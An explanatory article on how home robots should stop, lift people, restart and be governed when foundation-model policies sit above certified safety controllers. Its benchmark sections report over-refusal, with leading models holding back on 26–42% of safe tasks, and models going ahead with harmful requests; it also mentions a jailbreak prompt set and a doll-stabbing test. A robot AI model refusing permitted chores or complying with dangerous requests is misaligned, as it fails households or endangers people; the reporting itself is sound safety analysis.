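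People can seldom squeeze past a robot that has stopped in a doorway. E-BAR is unusually narrow, at 38 centimetres across the back and 49 across the front, but if it stopped in one of the 70-centimetre doorways Bolli and Asada designed it for, it would leave a gap of about 20 to 30 centimetres.

Good planning prevents most blocked passages. A robot can be set never to wait or park in doorways, in narrow halls or on stairs. If a protective stop happens there, the robot can move out slowly once the person has moved away. It should not do so after an emergency stop, so people must still be able to push it aside.

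### When the robot is holding a person up

Robots that lift and steady people must, above all, not let go when they stop. E-BAR, which Bolli and Asada built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a heavy wheeled base and a U-shaped padded fork that reaches around the user from behind. It can raise someone from the floor to standing, support them as they walk and catch them if they fall.

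The lift's motor turns a screw that weight on the fork cannot turn back, so the fork stays at whatever height it has reached when the motor stops. Cutting the power therefore holds the fork still, which makes the stop fail-passive for this task. The lift can exert more than 2,700 newtons, over three times the weight of an 80 kg user, but it takes about 45 seconds to rise fully, so there is usually time to press a stop button.

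If the motor fails halfway through a lift, locking alone leaves a frail person hanging by the arms. A lifting robot therefore also needs a manual control for lowering the person, which electric patient hoists commonly have for use after a power failure.

A robot has much less time to catch a fall. According to figures Bolli and Asada cite, older people begin to drop on average 688 milliseconds after losing their balance, and software can reliably predict the fall only about 250 milliseconds before the drop. Four airbags on the fork therefore have to inflate and grip the user's hips within 250 milliseconds. A burst of high-pressure air fills them to 80 or 90% in the first 200 milliseconds, and a regulated supply finishes filling them.

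The grip relies on friction. Two contact patches of 110 square centimetres each, at a pressure of 70 kilopascals and with a friction coefficient of 0.51, produce just enough force to hold 80 kg. The design has a roughly fiftyfold margin against bruising, but at this minimum contact area its only margin against slipping comes from the cautious choice of friction coefficient. In testing, small leaks kept the airbags from reaching full pressure, and the user slid down onto the solid fork underneath, which took the weight while the airbags kept the user steady. This result favours a mechanical backup under any device that has to keep working to hold someone.

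The evidence for E-BAR is limited. Bolli and Asada consulted three caregivers and four older people, and an adult outside that group tried the riskier tasks. Users triggered the airbags with a wireless joystick, which a falling person may be unable to use, and automatic fall detection was left to future work. Once the robot has it, it will need a rule that prevents a stop command from deflating the airbags while they are catching someone.

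Another design attaches the user to the robot with a harness. PCMag's *This Robot Is Designed to Catch Elderly People* (2022) describes a machine from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that senses a loss of balance and catches the user. A harness does not depend on friction with clothing, but Bolli and Asada report that older people strongly dislike wearing one and usually need help putting it on.

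Care homes already use powered lifting equipment. Ikeda and colleagues, at Japan's occupational safety institute, found records of accidents with powered bathing aids and confirmed on visits to care homes that the machines could catch or crush people. Adequate guards would have been too bulky for some special baths, so the researchers proposed rules for the staff who run them. A family at home has no staff to follow such rules. A Japanese project led by Isamu Kajitani, which ended in March 2025, developed test methods and safety guidelines for robots that help move people, including wearable ones, as groundwork for a national standard.

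### Hazards the robot has left in the room

Stopping the robot, by any method, does not turn off a hob, a running bath or a hot iron, close an open front door, or latch a stair gate. The halted robot may be safe to touch while the danger from one of these grows.

One remedy is for the robot to keep a list of everything it has switched on or opened. After a stop, it can switch off or close each item, or alert someone if it can't. The list has to survive a crash of the main computer. The alert has to reach someone who can act, because an owner at work can do little about a lit burner except phone a neighbour.

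A sounder rule is that the robot may start only devices that become safe on their own, so that the household's safety doesn't depend on the robot finishing its job. An electric kettle switches itself off when it boils, and most induction hobs stop heating when someone removes the pan. Stove guards cut the electricity to a hob when a sensor above it detects overheating.

The law mostly does not cover dangers from other equipment that keeps running after a robot stops. If a manufacturer designs several machines to work together, the EU regulation requires the stop controls to stop related equipment as well, where its continued running may be dangerous. A robot and a hob from different companies, first used together in somebody's kitchen, would probably not qualify. JIS B 8446-4 has an annex on hazards that develop in a chain, but it is only informative.

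### The cost of each extra response

No single stop response suits a robot that might face all six situations. But each additional response needs sensors that recognise when to use it, hardware that can carry it out, and evidence that both work and that the robot will not choose it at the wrong time. A robot with six responses can choose the wrong one in 30 ways, some of them serious, such as treating a person who needs support as one who wants to be free.

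The 97.5% handover success rate reached in research is far below the reliability that safety functions need. A robot that made ten handovers a day at that rate would fail about once every four days. If it ran four hours a day, that would be one failure per 16 hours of running, about 600 times the rate of dangerous failures allowed by even the lowest grade, PL a, which is one per 10,000 hours. Most failed handovers would hurt nobody, though, so this comparison overstates the danger.

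Removing tasks is easier than adding responses. If a manufacturer rules out hot liquids, stairs, hobs and lifting people, the only cases left in the table are the wrist and the doorway. The hand can then go slack without power, because the worst it will drop is a mug or a pile of towels. The manufacturer would still have to show that those drops are not dangerous, since the EU rule on falling pieces makes no exception for soft ones.

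A dedicated care robot can take the opposite approach. It can use a single type of stop, locking and holding its position with a manual way to lower the person, because none of its tasks needs a different one.

### Who may restart the robot

The Siemens cell that Ding and colleagues built has a restart interlock, which an operator clears on a control panel. The EU regulation also requires a deliberate restart after any stop, except that machines in automatic mode may restart on their own if this creates no hazard.

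Applying the factory rule to every stop would make a home robot unbearable. If family members crossed its path 20 times a day and each reset took half a minute, they would spend ten minutes a day looking after it, and somebody would soon find a way round the reset. The person who may clear a stop should depend on its cause:

| Why the robot stopped | Who clears the stop | What has to be true first |
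|---|---|---|
| Someone crossed its path | The robot itself | The person has moved away, and the robot has given a signal and waited a few seconds |
| It touched someone | An adult in the room | Nobody is hurt or trapped |
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | An adult in the room, who releases the button and then gives a separate start command | The adult has found out why somebody pressed it |
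| It fell, or a safety function failed | The manufacturer's service staff | They have found and repaired the fault |

Children may be able to use the restart controls in the middle rows. A five-year-old can copy a code after watching a parent type it, and toddlers tend to press buttons that light up. A manufacturer could require both an adult's unlocked phone to authorise the restart and a button press on the robot to show that somebody is next to it. A visitor without the phone could not restart the robot, but this does no harm as long as the visitor can still push it out of a doorway.

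A remote user has full authority over the robot but a poor view of the room. The owner at work, or a 1X employee with a headset, sees only what the robot's cameras show. If the robot stopped because a child crawled up behind its legs, the cameras may not show the child. A second camera in the room would help to meet the EU rule that a remote supervisor must be able to see the working area, but many families would not want one. Without it, a remote user should be able to stop the robot but not clear a contact stop or an emergency stop.

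A robot should resume automatically only if it can tell what caused the stop and that the cause has gone. Some stops will be false alarms, but a robot that resumes after each of them may also resume after a real one. If the same stop keeps recurring, the robot should call a person. When it does resume, it should look at the room again and start slowly instead of continuing the interrupted movement, because while it was waiting, someone may have moved the pan or sat down where the laundry basket was.

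## Foundation-model control above the safety controller

On the newest home robots, a foundation-model policy chooses almost every movement, including the first one after a stop. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how often such a policy makes a dangerous mistake. Engineers therefore place simpler systems beneath it that limit the robot's movements and can stop it. These systems can protect people from dangerous movements, but they do little to prevent a harmful task that the robot carries out slowly and gently.

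### From a request to a moving arm

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the mugs in the dishwasher. The details differ between manufacturers, but the process usually runs like this:

1. Cameras take pictures of the kitchen, and sensors in the joints measure the position of each limb.
2. A planning model combines the request with the pictures and picks the next step, such as picking up the blue mug.
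3. A vision-language-action model (VLA), the network that produces the movements, turns the step and the latest pictures into a short sequence of target positions for the joints. The sequence often covers about a second.
4. A faster controller adjusts the motors many times between one target and the next, so the arm stays on course even if the mug is heavier than expected.
5. The robot takes new pictures and the VLA produces the next sequence, often before the last one has run out.

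Google DeepMind's planning model follows a video feed and passes each movement to whichever vision-language-action model (VLA) the developer has connected (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's humanoid robot has three control layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the request, the middle one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 2.5 millimetres between two targets, and the fastest layer makes five corrections in that time. All three layers are trained networks.

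A foundation model always acts on slightly outdated camera images. If a robot walking at 0.5 metres a second completes a one-second sequence of movements before responding to new images, it can travel half a metre after a child steps out. A network connection adds to the delay, and Google DeepMind's newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. A protective stop therefore cannot depend on the model detecting the child first.

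### Why a policy has no failure rate

A relay maker can switch a batch of identical relays until they fail and publish how long they last. The figure also applies in a kitchen because the relay does the same job there as on the test bench.

Ordinary safety software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate from wear either. Under functional safety standards, which cover the reliability of safety functions, engineers instead write down what the software must do, keep the code short, review it and test every branch. This method fails for a policy because its behaviour comes from a vast number of values set during training, and no written specification covers every image the robot could encounter in every kitchen.

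A policy's measured error rate applies only to the homes, requests and software version in which it was measured. A policy that drops one mug in 500 in tidy flats might drop one in 20 where the mugs are glass and the worktop is wet. Duplicating a network also helps less than duplicating a relay, because two copies that receive the same picture tend to make the same mistake, while two relays seldom weld shut in the same hour.

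The main guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing standards, need extra methods, or have no adequate methods. A large policy used inside a safety function would probably fall into the last class today.

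A technical report contains no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, should contain some, since ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements". Part 2 gives guidance on the same three uses, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. The series also includes details on machine learning, according to BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to its catalogue entry.

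For a home robot, the practical choice among the three uses is the second, a network guarded by conventional safety functions.

### Three layers and a bag of shopping

In the layered design, the policy proposes each movement. A checker compares the movement with fixed limits on speed, force and location, and if it exceeds them, slows, shortens or rejects it before the command reaches the motors. The safety controller has its own sensors and can stop all motion regardless of what the policy and checker are doing.

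The checker can run on the main computer or on the safety controller. A limit that the risk assessment relies on, such as the speed cap that keeps a collision harmless, is a safety function and belongs on the safety controller. The main computer can handle a limit that only keeps the arm away from a vase. Limits on how close the robot may come to people are harder to place, because enforcing them requires a person detector. If that detector is also a trained network, it has no failure rate either, and it may count as a self-evolving component under the EU Machinery Regulation.

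Suppose a resident asks a wheeled robot to put the shopping away while her granddaughter, aged two, plays on the kitchen floor:

| What the policy proposes | What the checker does | What the safety controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the kitchen at 1.2 m/s, as people in the training videos did | Cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s | Stops the robot if its measured speed still exceeds the cap |
| Lifting a tin along a path that passes through the resident's head | Rejects the path, if the cameras show her | Stops the arm on contact, after the first impact |
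| Closing a cupboard door on the child's fingers | Limits the push | Stops the arm if the force passes its limit |
| Nothing, because the main computer has frozen with the arm raised | Nothing, if it runs on the same computer | Stops the arm when the regular signal fails to arrive |
| Putting the bleach on an open shelf 40 cm above the floor | Nothing | Nothing |

The third row depends on the force cap. A cap that suits an adult's arm would allow far too much force on a toddler's fingers in a door, so the robot needs a much lower cap for closing things. The last row doesn't depend on any numeric limit, because the bottle moves slowly to a place where the robot may put things, and nothing touches anyone.

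Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. In the bleach example, neither of the two lower layers stops the hazard, so only the policy can.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

A full one-litre bottle of bleach weighs about 1.1 kg, and the same bottle full of water weighs about 1 kg. A robot handing either one to a child would use almost the same speed, grip force and path. Handing over the bleach is dangerous because of the bottle's contents and the child's age, which force and speed limits do not take into account.

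A robot can turn on a gas ring with a small twist of the knob, well within any torque limit, and then walk away with every joint and sensor reading normal while a tea towel next to the ring starts to smoulder. Tablets differ in weight by fractions of a gram, and even the correct tablet is wrong to give if the patient has already taken it that morning. Limits on location or force cannot express a timing rule such as "not again before eight this evening".

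Some of these hazards appear while the robot is carrying out a harmless request. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that safeguards that only block unsafe actions do badly in such cases, because the robot has to both remove the hazard and finish the job.

A manufacturer can handle some hazards by location. It can mark the hob, the medicine cabinet and the cupboard under the sink as places the robot's hand may never enter, and the checker can enforce this without identifying the objects there. If somebody leaves a bottle of bleach on the worktop, the rule no longer covers it, and the household depends on the model to recognise the hazard.

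### Tests of hazard recognition

Google DeepMind has published a series of such tests named after Isaac Asimov, the novelist who invented the laws of robotics. The first came with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also tried out written rules of conduct, or "constitutions", for robots. The second, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in September 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based much of it on reports from American emergency departments and had people label the correct answers:

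| Part | Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and judge what a proposed action would do | 92.3% correct on the injury, averaged over three leading models; at best 74% on the action |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Spot the risk and give the last moment at which a humanoid could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the moment by up to 0.75 seconds on average |
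| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" | Point only to objects the robot may handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Scores fell as the test came closer to a robot's actual work. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with gaps of 27% and 40%. An error of 0.75 seconds is large in a kitchen, since a child running at 3 metres a second covers more than 2 metres in that time. Models small enough to fit on a robot generally did worse than large ones.

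All these models are now more than a year old, and some of the weakness was easy to fix with more training. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 extra examples, it broke the rules less often than any of the others. They hope that closing such gaps will let AI systems meet standards like ISO 13849-1, but a better score on 164 images would not directly show that a system meets such a standard, because it is not an hourly failure rate.

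Google DeepMind later tested models as planners that direct a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that the July 2026 planner did better than other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A manufacturer could therefore use this function to supplement a protective stop but could not count it as one.

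In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts meant to talk a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News reports that a system using the company's Gemini 4 Argon model responded safely 98.8% of the time, against 73.5% for the July planner. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%, possibly from a different measure. Both reports show a large improvement in four months. Argon helped train Gemini Robotics 2.5 but is a separate model, so its score may not carry over to the network that moves the arm.

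Tests on robots themselves have had worse results. *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian article by Știrile ProTV based on a British one, describes earlier research by the group Robocurve. A robot with a baby doll and a baguette in front of it was told to stab the object that was not the bread. Robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. The article does not name the models. In a home kitchen, steam or grease on the lens could also blur a robot's camera images.

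The broadest test with current models is a benchmark by Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*. It has 1,092 single scenes and 540 sequences of two to eight pictures, set in homes, offices, factories and public places. For each one, the model chooses whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add safeguards. In the sequences it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counts as fully correct only if the choice, the explanation of the risk and the next action are all right. These are some of the results for the sequences:

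| Model | Fully correct | Held back when the task was safe | Went ahead when it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |

The leading models mostly err towards caution, and Claude Opus 5.5 never simply went ahead with a harmful request. This is much better than in 2024, when the most cautious of nine household agents in another benchmark refused only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). But a robot that balks at two in five safe chores would frustrate its owner. RoboBrain, a smaller model made for robots, went ahead almost regardless of whether a request was harmful.

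Recognising a hazard was also easier than dealing with it. When GPT-6 Astra correctly identified that a task needed safeguards and why, it still failed to propose adequate handling in 27.1% of those sequences. The scoring was lenient, as a model needed to name only half of the necessary safeguards to pass.

A 3.4% error rate, though low for a test, is high for a product. If each of 100,000 robots met one situation a month in which it should not simply go ahead, that rate would produce about 41,000 wrong decisions a year. The real figure could be much lower, because Cui and colleagues chose difficult cases and used generated images. It could also be higher, because a robot at home has to find the evidence itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that agents that reliably approve sound actions when given all the evidence do far worse when they have to gather it.

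### How often a learned policy finishes the job

The best evidence from real homes comes from Figure, which in September 2026 published trials of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, using furniture and objects it had never encountered. It completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

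Figure compared this with an otherwise identical policy that had not been pretrained on Index, its large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That policy succeeded in 9% of attempts, or 8.3% according to the Kommersant column, so the videos very probably account for the gain.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each, and fold every towel so that its corners met within an inch. Figure fixed the scoring beforehand and gave no partial credit. For each chore, it used one version of the software in all 30 homes.

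At a 56% success rate per chore, a robot would complete three such chores in a row about 18% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would have to be nearly perfect and also cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Even in a narrow factory job, sorting car parts for Mercedes-Benz, robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time, and UA.News quotes DeepMind's Kanishka Rao as saying the remaining 4% would be difficult to close.

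A failed chore is usually harmless. An attempt counted as a failure if one toy was left under the sofa or if a person stepped in for safety. Infobae does not report how many of the 183 failures were safety interventions, which is the number that matters most for stopping. If the 420 attempts averaged ten minutes each, they took 70 hours in total, and one necessary stop every ten hours would account for only seven of the failures.

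A robot can also complete a chore unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran policies through simulated tasks and checked for excessive force, tilted or slipping objects and similar faults. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, policies broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs. Some rules are strict, such as not pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres. The simulations included no people, so the results measure careless handling, not injuries.

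Careless handling can still do damage. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an evaluation in which a leading AI model steered a robot's hand directly. The researchers stopped testing on the real robot after its actions damaged the hardware.

### How many stops a fleet needs

Even a reliable stop will sometimes fail if robots need it often. The following figures are assumptions, because no manufacturer of home robots publishes how often its robots have to stop to prevent harm:

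- A robot works 4 hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year.
- It needs one stop per 10 hours, which makes 146 a year.
- A fleet of 100,000 robots then needs 14.6 million stops a year.
- If one stop in 1,000 fails, 14,600 stops fail each year, or 40 a day.

If a robot needs to stop once every 10 hours and fails to do so one time in 1,000, it has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of running, which only just reaches PL a.

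| Chance that a needed stop fails | Dangerous failures per robot | Failed stops a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One per 10,000 hours, the bottom of PL a | 14,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One per million hours, the bottom of PL d | 146 |
| 1 in a million | One per 10 million hours, the top of PL d | About 15 |

The conversion is rough because it treats each failure as a separate event, whereas a welded relay fails every time until somebody repairs it. Most failed stops would also injure nobody. If one in 100 caused an injury, the first row would mean 146 injuries a year.

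The policy affects this total as much as the stop does. If a better policy needed a stop only once in 100 hours, every figure in the last column would fall by 90% without any change to the safety controller. ISO/IEC's guidance allows for this effect. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that changes how often a safety function has to act.

### Whether a certified lower layer is enough

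Some engineers hold that if the lower layer is certified, it does not matter what the policy does. In factories, the program that tells an arm which part to pick up has long been changed often and left uncertified, because the fence, the light curtain and the safety controller protect people from any movement the arm can make. The same argument applies to contact. If a home robot physically cannot hit anyone hard enough to injure them, it does not matter whether a faulty program or a neural network's mistake moved the arm.

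This seems right for injuries from the robot's own movement, provided that the limits suit the frailest person in the home and the stop itself is safe. A legged robot whose balance depends on a trained network does not yet meet the second condition, because its stop runs through software that nobody can grade.

The opposing view is that placing a foundation model above a safety controller fails for open-ended tasks. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that standards such as ISO 13482 cover physical behaviour, including collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises that it should decline a request. In their example, a care home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot should refuse, call a nurse and record the request, but a force limit would not make it do so.

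Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which is proposing its own certification scheme, and they overstate part of their evidence. They cite the ASIMOV-2.0 violation rates as proof that leading models fail in situations like this one, but in that test the models pointed at objects in pictures, with no patient or request for a drug involved.

Their main point holds without that evidence, because the factory argument rests on the unstated assumption that someone has already checked that the task itself is harmless. That is true of a fenced arm that handles one kind of part, but not of a home robot that accepts any request. How much protection a certified lower layer gives therefore depends on the robot's tasks. If the robot folds laundry and picks up toys, the layer covers nearly everything that could seriously hurt someone. If it also fetches medicine and cooks, the layer covers perhaps the easier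 half of the problem, and the rest depends on a model that at best gets about six in ten test cases fully right.

### What an update does to an earlier approval

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026 and version 2.5 in November, little more than three months later. Evidence about one version of a policy loses much of its value when the next replaces it. Demonstrating PL d from operating hours alone takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A robot that works 4 hours a day runs for 400 hours in 100 days, so 7,500 robots would have to run in their owners' homes for that whole period, without a dangerous failure, before the next version was released.

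A model's average score can also improve while some of its behavior gets worse. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its share of fully correct answers on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of cases in which it called a person when it could have recovered by itself rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern between models. The GR00T-N1.7 policy completed far more tasks than the older OpenVLA-7B but broke safety rules in more of its runs.

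Because the safety controller is separate from the foundation model, an update to the model can leave the controller's software unchanged. Earlier measurements of contact force and stopping time then still hold, provided that the robot keeps to the speeds, loads and postures of the original tests. The risk assessment, however, may not hold. An update that teaches the robot to make tea adds the hazard of boiling water. One that makes the robot take more risks, so that it needs a stop every 5 hours instead of every 10, doubles the failed stops in the fleet to 29,200 a year.

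Eide and Holt propose replacing one-time approval with permission that a robot has to earn and can lose. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot whose software stays frozen, or changes only through controlled updates, may work with more autonomy than one that keeps learning on site. Evidence from a hospital or care home does not count towards permission to work in a private household.

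In their example for an institution, a robot must run for at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Even a run of 400 hours with no interventions would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours, which is three times the limit. In a home, at four hours a day, it would also take 100 days with a supervisor in the kitchen. The manufacturer would therefore have to do most of the evaluation before releasing an update, using a fixed set of tests that includes every hazard an earlier version handled correctly.

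Households also adapt to what their robot can do. A family may leave the hob unguarded because its robot cannot cook, and an overnight update could add that ability without anyone at home noticing. New abilities should therefore stay off until an adult in the home turns them on, and each should come with a notice of the hazard it brings.
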